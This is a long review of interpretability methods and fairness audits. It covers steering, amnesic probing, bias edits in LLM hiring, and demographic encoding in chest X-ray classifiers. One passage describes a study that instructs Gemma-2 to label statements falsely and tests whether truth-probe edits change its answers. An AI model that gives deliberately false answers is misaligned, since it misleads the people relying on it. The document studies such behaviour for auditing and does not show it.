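Steering adds a direction to the features or subtracts one. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, gave models phrases such as "Paris is part of". They subtracted the direction for "part of France" at every layer and added the one for "part of Germany". They counted the edit as a success if the model then gave Germany a higher probability than France.

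In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions identified the right category in 75% of cases, averaged over five subject areas, and steering succeeded in 56%. Steering with random directions of the same size succeeded in 0.14%, so the steering result did not come from disturbing the features in general.

In Qwen3 14B, the directions identified the right category for 80% of organisms, but steering succeeded for only 12%. Sakata and colleagues treat this as a case where a model encodes information but the extracted directions have little control over its answers. The researchers had kept only examples that the model could already classify correctly, so it must have used information about the kind of organism in some form that these edits did not change.

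### Deleting a property

Amnesic probing removes a property from the features and passes what remains to the model's own later layers. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) applied it to BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They used iterative nullspace projection to delete grammatical properties from the last layer before word prediction. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. Before any deletion, BERT identified 94% of the words.

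| Property | Accuracy of a linear probe | Directions deleted | Words identified after deletion | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name, such as person or place | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could easily detect where phrases start, but deleting this information did not hurt the model's performance. Across the six properties tested, the probe's accuracy was almost unrelated to the damage from deletion. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because the edit deleted 738 of 768 dimensions, and deleting random dimensions did nearly as much damage.

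Elazar and colleagues also checked whether deletion had removed more than the property. They gave the correct value back to the model as an extra input and retrained the word-prediction layer. Accuracy recovered fully for part of speech but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so deleting grammatical relations had removed other information too.

The findings also depended on the task. In the test above, BERT's input included the word it had to identify. When the researchers hid that word, as in BERT's training, deleting information about where phrases start or end lowered accuracy by 0.8 or 1.5 percentage points, compared with less than half a point for random deletion.

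Kumar and colleagues later showed that iterative projection can ruin classifiers that never used the deleted attribute, so the large drops are weaker evidence than they first seemed. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) found in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* that the method also changes features at random, and that erasing the difference between group averages is more precise.

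### What a truth probe reads and what drives the answer

A direction can affect a model's answers even if the features that best match it have little effect. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that distinguishes true from false statements in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They instructed the model to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly. At layer 20, the probe had an AUC of 0.98, and deleting its whole direction changed 18% of the answers.

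They then used a sparse autoencoder to split the features into 16,384 units. They ranked the units by how closely each one's direction matched the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to a small change in the unit. Only 12 units were in the top 100 of both lists. The table shows the effect of deleting different sets of 16 units.

| Units deleted | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
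|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Closest match to the probe's direction | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Greatest sensitivity of the answer | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Editing the units that best matched the probe changed its score more than editing the units on both lists, but changed half as many answers. The most effective set was still chosen using the probe, based on both how well each unit matched it and how active the unit was. So the probe was informative, but its weights alone were a poor guide to what the model used.

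The gap was smaller on statements that the researchers had not used to rank the units. On those statements, deleting units on both lists changed 12.2% of answers, while deleting units that ranked high only for the probe changed 8.5%. The edits did not make the model honest. Nearly all the changed answers went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

Deleting more units could hide an effect. Deleting 96 units from both lists changed 31% of the answers, but deleting all 126 changed only 10%, because the last 30 pushed the answers in the opposite direction. An auditor who tried only the largest edit would have greatly underestimated these units' influence.

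### Race and gender in hiring decisions

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models whether to interview job applicants. The résumés differed only in names or other details that indicated race or gender, and every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. In simple tests, interview rates differed by less than 2 percentage points between groups. Adding a company's name, location and description of its culture widened the gap. For Mistral Small 24B, it grew from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates.

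The gap alone shows that the model used the names, because nothing else differed. The edit tests whether the effect passes through particular directions. Karvonen and Marks calculated the difference between two groups' average features, scaled it by how much each feature varies, and set every input to the midpoint along the resulting direction:

new x = x − (u′x − b) u

Here u is the direction, scaled to length 1, and b is the midpoint between the groups' average positions along it. If the averages are 4 and 2, b is 3, and the edit moves someone at 5 to 3. The researchers made this edit for race and gender together, at every layer and for every word or part of a word.

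Across four open models, the edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. The directions came from artificial decision scenarios rather than from the résumés. The edit also reduced gaps on résumés without names, where the only clue to race was membership of an alumni network at a historically Black or a mostly White university. Karvonen and Marks consider this their best evidence that the models had inferred race from the university, though they acknowledge that a university also signals other things, such as prestige.

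The side effects varied by model. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. Acceptance rates in settings without bias changed by at most 1.8 points. A simpler edit that set the position to 0 instead of the midpoint worked for Mistral and Gemma-2 but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. If real inputs lie around 2 and 4, the later layers may never have received a value of 0 before.

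Other models seem to be biased in the same direction. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, tested 29 models on 177 occupations. The models trained to follow instructions selected female candidates 13% more often than otherwise identical male candidates, and Black candidates 8% more often than otherwise identical White candidates.

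Differences inside a model do not always affect its decisions. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), steering models along an "expertise" direction changed how many candidates they hired. Candidates' positions along this direction differed by race and gender, but their hiring rates did not differ significantly by either. The differences in position may have been too small to change many yes-or-no decisions, or other influences may have offset them.

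### When an edit changes more than race

A direction that separates two groups may also carry other attributes that differ between them. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) found sparse autoencoder units in two Gemma-2 models that responded to mentions of Black patients. Strengthening these units raised the share of patients the models classified as at risk of becoming belligerent by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening units for white patients changed it by −1 and 9 points, respectively.

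They conclude that making a patient "more Black" raised the predicted risk. But the unit in the smaller model also responded to gunshot wounds, incarceration and altercations with the police, so strengthening it could have made the model expect violence directly rather than because of the patient's race. The experiment shows that the model links race with these other topics, but it does not separate their effects.

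Edits can also be stronger than anything in normal use. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) doubled features for "Black" or "White" and copied them into OLMo-7B-Instruct while it assessed hospital notes. The model predicted a risk of depression 8.3 points more often for patients it treated as Black. Stating the patient's race in the prompt produced a gap of 4.3 points. The estimates are too uncertain to establish that the two gaps differ, but an auditor measuring the size of a bias should prefer the estimate from ordinary text.

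A change in the output doesn't prove that the edit replaced the original attribute. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports that adding a gender direction in Llama-2-7B made the model favour words for the intended gender in 93% of cases. But a new probe could still identify the original gender with 99% accuracy, up from 78% before the edit. The paper's own method succeeded in 99% of cases and lowered the probe's accuracy to 63%, but it also lowered the accuracy of a probe for profession from 56% to 50%.

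The same problem would affect edits to a disease network. Let c be the average features of Black patients minus those of White patients, and let w be the prediction layer's weights for effusion. Adding c to any patient's features changes the effusion score by w′c, the difference between the two groups' average scores. Because effusion rates in MIMIC-CXR differ by race, the edit would change the output even of a network that responded only to fluid. Calculating c from patients with the same diagnosis would remove much of this effect.

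### Can an edit create the pathway it seems to find?

Makelov and colleagues raise a more technical objection. They describe a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden features:

features = (x, 0, x), and output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third

The first feature varies with the input but cannot affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0. Only the third carries the input to the output. Suppose researchers patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction that combines the first two features equally. The features change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The edit makes the network behave as if its input were 5, but only through the second feature, which is always 0 without the edit.

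They report the same effect in GPT-2. In the test sentence, Mary and John went to a store, and the last words are "John gave a bottle of milk to", so the next word should be "Mary". They searched one component of the model for the direction that best reversed the model's preference for the right name. Patching this direction reduced the preference by 47%, although replacing all of the component's features did not reduce it at all. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the component's output, the reduction fell to 14%. A direction in the model's main stream of features kept most of its effect after the same removal.

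In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They apply the check to the third feature in the small network, which everyone agrees is the real pathway. After they remove the part that cannot affect the output, patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the check would wrongly reject the real pathway. They also note that the GPT-2 edit changed the model's choice of name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything.

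Makelov and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. They accept that the distinction between real and idle features is artificial in the small network, because rotating its features can make the two swap roles. They argue that such a rotation is implausible in GPT-2, where it would have to combine features from different components. They also consider a 47% reduction important even if the chosen name rarely changes, because several components may contribute to the choice.

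The reply shows that their check is not a reliable test by itself, but the danger for auditors remains. Checking whether an edit produces unusual features is not enough either, because patching the third feature gives (1, 0, 5), which no input to the small network can produce either. A better warning sign in GPT-2 was that editing a single direction had a large effect while replacing the whole component did not. The risk is greatest when researchers search for the direction that best produces the expected output. Karvonen and Marks instead calculated their direction from group averages and tested it on different data.

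### What a changed or unchanged output establishes

A changed output shows that the later layers can respond to the edit. It is good evidence that the model uses the edited information if random edits of the same size have much less effect, the edited values stay close to those of real inputs, and the model still performs its other tasks. To attribute the effect to race, researchers must also rule out the effects of other attributes that the edit changed. The effect of an unusually strong edit is a poor measure of how much the attribute matters in practice.

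An unchanged output shows only that this particular edit did not matter for the inputs tested. Makelov and colleagues mention evidence that normally inactive components can take over when researchers disable others. Information may also be spread too widely for a small edit to remove it. In realistic clinical tasks, Ahsan and Wallace found that stating a patient's race significantly changed the models' scores, yet deleting seven to nine race-related units changed the scores by less than 3% and barely reduced the racial differences. The edit had therefore missed most of the information about race that the models used.

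They could recognise this failure because changing the text had already shown them that an effect existed. An auditor cannot change a patient's race in an X-ray as easily as a word in a text. The auditor could instead train a similar network with a deliberate racial shortcut, as Jabbour and colleagues did, and check that the edit detects it. If it does, a null result for the original network would be more convincing, though the original could still hold the information in a different place.

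## Do encoded demographics explain why a model is less accurate for some groups?

Encoded demographics probably explain part of why networks miss disease more often in some age groups than in others. The evidence that encoded race explains racial gaps is weaker. Some of these gaps shrink or disappear when the test patients in each group have similar ages and diseases, and erasing race from the features has so far changed racial gaps only a little.

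Studies also differ in what they mean by "less accurate". One may compare AUCs, while another compares error rates at a single threshold. Error rates can differ between groups even when the AUCs are equal, so some apparent contradictions between studies come from comparing results on different measures.

### The underdiagnosis finding

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained networks on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection, and all three together (707,626 images). They studied the label "no finding". A false positive for this label is an ill patient whom the network classifies as healthy, so they called the false-positive rate the underdiagnosis rate. If a hospital used such a network to decide whom doctors see first, these patients would wait longer.

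On MIMIC-CXR, the rate was higher for women, Black and Hispanic patients, patients under 20, and patients with Medicaid, public insurance for people on low incomes. It was often higher still for patients in two of these groups. Only the MIMIC-CXR data included race and insurance, so the findings about them come from one hospital. In the NIH data, the rate was highest for men and for patients over 80, although only 37 test images of patients over 80 had the "no finding" label.

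The network was generally less likely to call a healthy person ill in the groups it underdiagnosed more often. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argued that this pattern indicates selective underdiagnosis, because random errors would raise both error rates. They were right to rule out random errors, but the pattern only shows that patients in these groups tend to get higher "no finding" scores, whether they are ill or healthy. Possible causes include a demographic shortcut, differences between the patients, and errors in the labels.

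### The dispute over the test data

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) objected in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning* that the experiment could not identify the cause. The test images came from random splits of the same collections as the training images, so both had the same flaws. The groups differed in age and in how common each disease was, and doctors might have missed disease more often in some groups, which would make the labels wrong. In CheXpert, for example, 7% to 9% of scans from women over 40 have the "no finding" label, depending on race, compared with 14% to 21% of scans from women under 40. They argued that with such differences, a single threshold will produce unequal error rates.

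A difference in disease rates is not enough to make underdiagnosis rates differ between groups. The underdiagnosis rate counts only ill patients, so adding healthy people to a group leaves it unchanged. The rate can differ if the groups' ill patients differ, for instance in age or severity of illness, or if the network adjusts its scores to each group's disease rate, which is the demographic shortcut that worried researchers.

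Wrong labels can also distort comparisons of accuracy between groups. Suppose two groups each have 100 ill and 100 healthy patients, and doctors overlooked the disease in 20 ill members of group B. The records then list 80 members of B as ill and 120 as healthy. A network that repeats the doctors' mistakes agrees with every record and appears fair, although it misses 20 ill people. If the network instead diagnosed everyone correctly, it would appear to raise false alarms for 20 of the 120 members of B recorded as healthy, or 17%.

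Bernhardt and colleagues conclude from this kind of reasoning that a fair network can be mistaken for a biased one, or vice versa. But the correct network in the example appears to overdiagnose group B, which is the opposite of what Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues observed. Cases that doctors missed could therefore hide a network's underdiagnosis, but a network that detected those cases would not produce the reported pattern.

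The labels that a program extracted from the reports are also noisy. In CheXpert, the "no finding" labels had an F1 score of only 0.76 against radiologists' annotations. (F1 combines the share of positive labels that are correct with the share of true cases found, and 1 is perfect.) Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had warned that the program might work less well for some groups and that the labels might contain doctors' biases. Bernhardt and colleagues claimed only that these data could not settle whether the networks were fair.

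### Balancing the test patients

Test-set resampling checks whether a gap in accuracy between groups comes from differences in their patient populations. Researchers keep the network unchanged and draw a new test set from the old one, using some scans several times and others not at all, so that the groups match on chosen characteristics. Glocker and colleagues made the racial groups equal in size, with similar ages and disease rates.

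Suppose a network misclassifies as healthy 35% of ill patients under 40 and 15% of older ill patients, regardless of race. If 15% of the ill White patients and 40% of the ill Black patients are under 40, the underdiagnosis rate is 18% for White patients and 23% for Black patients. In a test set resampled so that a quarter of the ill patients in each racial group are under 40, both rates are 20%.

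The table shows results on real data. For "no finding", it gives the share of ill patients the network classified as healthy, and for effusion, the share of cases the network detected.

| Label and test data | White, original | Black, original | White, balanced | Black, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No finding, CheXpert | 20% | 23% | 20% | 20% |
| No finding, MIMIC-CXR | 19% | 25% | 20% | 21% |
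| Effusion, CheXpert | 77% | 71% | 78% | 72% |
| Effusion, MIMIC-CXR | 84% | 79% | 85% | 80% |

After resampling, the racial gap for "no finding" disappeared on CheXpert and fell from 6 percentage points to 1 on MIMIC-CXR. Glocker and colleagues suggest that the CheXpert gap came mainly from the patients in the test set, not from a biased network. However, balancing ages in the test set does not make a network better at diagnosing young people. If the network uses youth as a sign of good health, it will miss more disease in Black patients, who are younger on average in these datasets. This would still happen in a hospital, even though resampling removes the effect from the test results.

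The balanced results are also less certain than they appear. CheXpert's test set contains only 312 "no finding" scans from Black patients. The 95% confidence interval for the share of these that the network recognised was 80–88% before resampling and 80–82% after, although resampling reuses scans and adds no new patients. Balancing the racial groups created a small gap between the sexes. The network had recognised 79% of "no finding" scans for each sex, but in the balanced set it recognised 82% for men and 78% for women.

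The effusion gap barely changed. In the balanced sets, Black patients without effusion also had a lower false-alarm rate than White patients without it (18% against 21% on CheXpert, and 16% against 22% on MIMIC-CXR). The network therefore tended to give Black patients lower effusion scores whether or not they had effusion. Its AUC for Black patients was slightly lower than for White patients on CheXpert (0.85 against 0.87) and slightly higher on MIMIC-CXR (0.90 against 0.89). Using race as a shortcut would lower scores this way, but so would differences that resampling did not balance, such as the amount of fluid or other illnesses that can look like effusion.

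Glocker and colleagues also tested each network on the other dataset, and the gaps stayed much the same. On MIMIC-CXR, both networks classified 25% of ill Black patients and 19% of ill White patients as healthy. Glocker and colleagues therefore suggest that the gaps may be due to the test patients rather than the training data. This is weak evidence against a shortcut, since the networks would learn similar shortcuts from the two training sets. In both sets, Black patients are younger, have less effusion and are more often labelled "no finding".

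### Networks that encode less, at home and in new hospitals

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), Yang, Zhang and colleagues make the strongest case that encoding matters. They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, covering four labels, four demographic attributes (age, race, sex, and sex and race combined), six training methods, 12 settings for each method and three random seeds. They measured encoding with a transfer test and unfairness as the difference between two groups in the rate of missed disease. This difference reached 30 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100.

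Networks that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps, as in Brown and colleagues' ShorT experiments.

| Label | Attribute | Correlation between encoding and gap |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | Age | 0.82 |
| No finding | Sex and race | 0.81 |
| Cardiomegaly | Age | 0.81 |
| Effusion | Race | 0.71 |
| Pneumothorax | Sex | 0.59 |

These correlations are high, although judging by the p-values, each was calculated from only about 25 to 35 networks or averages of networks. They do not show that encoding caused the gaps, because a training method can change how strongly a network encodes age and also change its errors for some other reason.

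Some training methods nearly closed the gaps without much loss of AUC. For cardiomegaly, ordinary networks had a gap of about 20 points between the oldest and youngest groups. Adversarial training could close it, and so could GroupDRO, which gives more weight to the groups for which the network does worst. GroupDRO does not directly penalise encoding, so a smaller gap does not have to come from removing demographic information.

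Fairness on MIMIC-CXR often failed to carry over to other hospitals. Across 16 combinations of label and attribute, the correlation between a network's fairness gap on MIMIC-CXR and its gap on outside data reached 0.98, but it was negative in five cases and below 0.5 in three more. In another experiment, a network trained on CheXpert to predict "no finding" had almost no gap between men and women on that dataset. On MIMIC-CXR, its underdiagnosis rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, so it underdiagnosed women more often than men.

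Yang and colleagues then asked which network a developer should choose without access to the new hospital's data. They compared eight rules for choosing among networks with an AUC close to that of the best ordinary one, and tested the chosen networks in 42 settings, using five outside datasets. Choosing the network whose features revealed least about the attribute led to smaller gaps, on average, than choosing the one with the smallest gap on the original data. Adversarial training also gave the smallest average gaps of the six methods.

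One would expect this if networks had used demographic associations that did not hold elsewhere. The p-values, some below 10⁻⁹⁰, overstate the strength of the evidence. A rank test on 42 settings cannot produce a value that small, so the calculation must have treated the 1,000 random resamples of the settings as separate observations. It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from weaker encoding rather than from other effects of the training methods.

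For "no finding", networks with smaller gaps in error rates between groups had larger gaps in calibration, and the correlation between the two was −0.85 for age. A network is calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 30% chance of disease, about 30% have it. A network with equal error rates can still overestimate the risk in one group and underestimate it in another.

Yang and colleagues (2025) compared CheXzero, a foundation model trained on X-rays and their reports, with three radiologists. On 666 CheXpert images, CheXzero's rates of missed disease differed more between groups than the radiologists' average rates did. If the disease were simply harder to see in some groups, the radiologists would probably have had similar gaps. Yang and colleagues suggest that CheXzero's encoding of demographics could explain its larger gaps, but the comparison does not test this.

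### Erasing race barely changes racial gaps in AUC

Kim and colleagues found little connection between how much a classifier depended on race and how unequal its results were. For each of nine foundation models and ten findings, they calculated the AUC separately for White, Black, Asian and other patients and subtracted the lowest from the highest. This gap averaged 0.069. It was 30 to 75 times the AUC lost by erasing race, depending on the model. DINOv2 had one of the largest losses from erasing race but the smallest gap between groups.

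The ratio is less informative than it looks, because the highest of four estimates exceeds the lowest even when the groups do not differ. If all four groups had the same true AUC and each estimate had a standard error of 0.03, the average gap would be about 0.06. Confidence intervals that exclude zero are not evidence of a real difference, since a gap calculated this way cannot be negative. Averaged over models and findings, the groups' AUCs lay between 0.752 and 0.767, so no group did much worse overall. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that chance variation in the smaller groups contributes to the gap.

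For six of the models, they also erased race and measured the racial gap again.

| Information erased | Average racial gap in AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.071 |
| Race | 0.070 |
| Heart failure and atrial fibrillation | 0.079 |
| Race, heart failure and atrial fibrillation | 0.079 |

Erasing heart disease made the gap slightly larger, apparently because it damaged the classifiers more for some groups than others. A separate test erased heart failure, atrial fibrillation and age, the three attributes most closely tied to the findings, and measured the gaps between sexes and between age groups. Across 120 combinations, the average gap changed by only 0.0003, and it shrank in 58 of them. The gap for effusion fell from 0.018 to 0.006, while the gap for atelectasis rose from 0.031 to 0.038.

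### Erasing demographics narrows an age gap in missed disease

*Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* reports a different result. Askari and Golnari used LEACE to erase sex, race and age together from the features of BiomedCLIP and RAD-DINO, then trained new CheXpert classifiers with one hidden layer on the edited features. They chose one threshold per label for all patients and compared each group's underdiagnosis rate with that of the largest group, which for age was patients aged 60 to 80.

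| Group | BiomedCLIP, before | BiomedCLIP, after | RAD-DINO, before | RAD-DINO, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 0.167 | 0.054 | 0.136 | 0.101 |
| 40 to 60 | 0.086 | 0.035 | 0.069 | 0.051 |
| Black patients, compared with White | 0.095 | 0.044 | 0.106 | 0.096 |

The original BiomedCLIP classifiers were 16.7 percentage points more likely to call ill patients healthy if they were under 40 than if they were aged 60 to 80. After erasure, this gap was 5.4 points, and it narrowed in all three training runs. The change in the racial gap was too uncertain to show that it had narrowed.

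BiomedCLIP also lost more information about age. After erasure, a small network could predict age group from BiomedCLIP's features with an AUC of only 0.56, compared with 0.69 for RAD-DINO. It makes sense that the model that lost more age information improved more, but two models are too few to establish a pattern.

For patients over 80, the BiomedCLIP gap changed from −0.027 to 0.035. Before erasure, the classifiers missed disease less often in this group than in patients aged 60 to 80, and afterwards they missed it more often. The results are differences between groups, so they do not show whether the gap for young patients narrowed because the classifiers missed disease less often in young patients or more often in older ones.

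The improvement does not prove that the original classifiers used age either. Linear erasure shifts even a score that depends only on disease, as He and colleagues proved. Here it lowers the "no finding" scores of young people, who are more often healthy.

We can estimate the size of this effect from CheXpert, where 15% of scans from White women under 40 and 7% from those over 40 have the "no finding" label. Suppose a normally distributed score ignores age, has an AUC of 0.87 and calls 20% of ill patients healthy. Equalising the two groups' average scores would lower that rate to about 17% for the younger group if the older group's rate stayed at 20%. This effect could account for nearly all of RAD-DINO's 3.5-point improvement, but less than a third of BiomedCLIP's 11.3-point improvement. The remaining improvement is consistent with a shortcut based on age, or with signs that age and disease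 share.

### Does the conflict come from the measure?

The two studies differ in more than their conclusions.

| | Kim and colleagues | *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
| Labels | ten findings, without "no finding" | "no finding" |
| Classifier | linear | one hidden layer |
| Erased before measuring age gaps | heart failure, atrial fibrillation, age | sex, race, age |
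| Gap measured in | AUC | ill patients called healthy |

The last row could explain much of the disagreement. Suppose "no finding" scores average 0 for ill patients and 2 for healthy ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, and the classifier adds 0.6 to the score of everyone under 40. With a threshold of 1, it labels 16% of ill older patients and 34% of ill younger patients as healthy. Subtracting the 0.6 closes this gap. The AUC within each age group is 0.92 before and after the subtraction, because changing everyone's score by the same amount does not change their order.

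Kim and colleagues' test on race is almost exactly this case. They erase race by subtracting the same amount from the features of everyone in a racial group. With a fixed linear classifier, this subtraction cannot change the AUC within any group, so the gap can change only because they retrain the classifier. The gap's tiny change from 0.071 to 0.070 is therefore weak evidence about whether the classifiers used race to raise or lower a whole group's scores.

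Their test on age is more informative. Erasing age changes the features by an amount that depends on each patient's age, which can reorder patients within a broad age group. But the test still measures ranking and could miss a large change in how many patients fall on each side of the threshold. Kim and colleagues found that at a fixed threshold, the false-positive rates of racial and age groups differed by 0.14 to 0.17, much more than their AUCs did. In their main text, they report how erasure affected the AUC gaps but not how it affected the false-positive gaps. Comparing the false-positive gaps before and after erasure would be the most direct way to find out whether the two studies really disagree.

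In *Drop the shortcuts*, Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024) measured both kinds of gap on the same networks. They rotated, stretched, shrank and warped X-rays during training to make demographics harder to recognise. Networks trained to identify Black patients from these images had an AUC of 0.83, down from 0.95. Networks trained to detect disease from the images also encoded demographics less strongly.

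| Attribute | AUC gap, ordinary training | AUC gap, distorted images | Error-rate gap, ordinary training | Error-rate gap, distorted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.040 | 0.035 | 0.055 | 0.052 |
| Age | 0.114 | 0.125 | 0.208 | 0.179 |
| Sex | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.027 | 0.021 |

For age and sex, the gap in AUC grew while the gap in error rates shrank, so whether the method seemed to work would depend on the measure. But the confidence intervals are too wide to establish that any of these changes is real. With ordinary training, the interval for the age gap in error rates runs from −0.060 to 0.476.

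Wang and colleagues report relative reductions in error rates of 5% for race, 14% for age and 22% for sex, or 0.3, 2.9 and 0.6 percentage points in absolute terms. The largest relative improvement was for sex, which networks could still recognise from the distorted images with an AUC of 0.99. It is therefore doubtful that the gap narrowed because the images no longer revealed patients' sex.

Sutariya and Petersen's 2026 study of image preprocessing suggests that ordinary choices in preparing the data may also weaken a model's encoding of race. This might limit the model's use of race as a shortcut, but only comparing error rates across groups could show whether it makes diagnoses more equally accurate.

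### Why features without demographics can still be unfair

Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023) argue in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* that removing all demographic information, a seemingly obvious remedy if encoding does contribute to accuracy gaps, is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness.

Features contain no information about a patient's group only if they have the same distribution in every group. A classifier that uses such features must diagnose disease equally often in each group, as in the edema experiments described earlier, so it makes errors whenever the disease is more common in one group. In MIMIC-CXR, effusion rates are 27% for White patients and 16% for Black patients, so the classifier's error rates in the two groups must add up to at least 11 percentage points, even if every effusion is plainly visible.

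A weaker requirement is that the features have the same distribution across racial groups among patients with the same diagnosis. The features may still encode race, because the proportion of patients who are ill can differ between groups. Error rates are then equal, but patients with the same result can have a different risk depending on their group. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of patients with effusion and 20% of those without it, regardless of race. At the effusion rates in MIMIC-CXR, 60% of the flagged White patients have effusion, compared with 43% of the flagged Black patients.

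Neither requirement accounts for differences in severity, either. If half of the ill patients in one group have severe disease but only a quarter in another do, a backbone that gives both groups identical feature distributions must make some mild cases in the second group look severe, or some severe cases in the first look mild. Petersen and colleagues point out that it can do this only by treating similar patients from different groups differently. The final prediction layer then appears neutral because the backbone has already treated patients unequally.

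Some encoded information may even be useful. Breast tissue can obscure parts of a chest X-ray, and a network should be less confident when it does. The same information also helps to predict a patient's sex. A network that represents such physical differences directly could also work better, for example for patients of mixed race, than one that assigns people to fixed categories. Petersen and colleagues describe this as an idealised possibility and do not claim that existing networks generally achieve it.

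They object to removing demographic information completely, but accept that discouraging features from encoding demographics more strongly than the diagnosis requires may help. This is compatible with the results from new hospitals, because Yang and colleagues chose the networks that encoded the least demographic information among those that still diagnosed disease well, without requiring that they encode none.

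## What can an audit of learned demographic features establish?

An auditor's access to a disease model limits what they can conclude about it. A hospital that buys a chest X-ray classifier may see only its scores. A researcher working with another group's foundation model may get its features but not the network that produces them. A model's developer can inspect the whole network and retrain it. More access allows more tests, but none of them can prove that a model ignores race.

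| Access | Usable tests | Strongest conclusion | Common overclaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores and patient records | Error rates by group, correlation of scores with age among healthy patients, AUC on matched patients | Scores differ with the attribute among patients with the same diagnosis | "Error rates differ, so the model uses race" |
| Frozen features | Probes, plots, erasure followed by retraining, the matched test for shortcuts and overlap | The features encode the attribute, and a new classifier of the tested kind loses a measured amount of accuracy without it | "A probe can read race, so the model uses it" |
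| Full model | Swapping, deleting or shifting features, with random edits for comparison | This model's output depends on the edited features for the inputs tested | "The edit changed only race" or "nothing changed, so the model ignores race" |
| Means to retrain | Varying how strongly networks encode the attribute, planting a shortcut on purpose | Networks trained this way tend to be less fair when they encode the attribute more strongly | "The same is true of the model already in use" |

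Even a developer with full access to the model should begin with its scores, because those are what doctors and patients receive. Only the scores show whether a group is worse off. An auditor who can submit new images can also edit X-rays and measure how the score changes, but this tests the model's use of race only if the edits change the information about race and nothing else.

Kim and colleagues describe encoding as an upper bound on what an attribute contributes to predictions. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but the earlier heart ratio example shows that it is not a strict bound.

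They also suggest where to start when there are too many attributes to test. An auditor would calculate the odds ratio between each attribute and each finding among the hospital's own patients, then test the pairs with the strongest associations first. Accuracy losses were larger for stronger associations in nine of ten findings, but the size of this pattern varied, so hospitals would need to repeat the calculation. Race ranked 14th of 24 attributes by accuracy lost, so an auditor who looked only for large losses might never test it. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend checking protected attributes as well.

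### Two checks that need only scores

*Shortcut or Overlap?* proposes two checks for an auditor who has the model's scores and the patients' ages and diagnoses. The first is the Spearman correlation between score and age among patients without the disease. Because none of them has the disease, a higher disease rate in older people cannot by itself produce a correlation. The second is how much the AUC falls when the auditor compares patients with the disease only to patients without it who are of similar age.

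Suppose a score averages 1.5 points higher in people with glaucoma than in healthy people, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. People with glaucoma are also one standard deviation older on average. One classifier uses this score alone, and another adds half a point to it for each standard deviation of age.

| | Ignores age | Adds points for age |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of score with age, healthy people | 0 | 0.43 |
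| AUC, all patients | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| AUC, age-matched patients | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Fall in AUC | 0 | 0.07 |

The classifier that uses age does better on all patients and worse on matched ones. An ordinary accuracy test would favour it.

For classifiers on frozen features, Sharma found correlations of 0.07 to 0.11 on ODIR-5K and 0.26 to 0.30 on PAPILA, where the healthy people were younger. For the two chest X-ray findings, the correlations were 0.16 to 0.27.

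Neither check identifies the cause. If healthy ageing makes the optic disc look slightly more glaucomatous, a classifier that uses only the disc will give older people higher scores. Some people recorded as healthy may also have early disease, which becomes more common with age. In PAPILA, the people with the ten highest-scoring healthy eyes were 15 years older than those with the ten lowest-scoring, but the two groups had similar estimated cup-to-disc ratios. This is some evidence against the first explanation, although samples of ten could reveal only a large difference. The fall in AUC is as ambiguous as any other drop after matching.

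A correlation near zero does not rule out a problem either, because the Spearman correlation, like ShorT's measure of separation, detects only a steady rise or fall with age.

### Fine-tuning can invalidate an audit

Developers often fine-tune a foundation model (train it further on their own images) before using it. Sharma fine-tuned RETFound by training the last 4 of its 24 blocks and a new prediction layer. The table gives the range over three training runs on each dataset.

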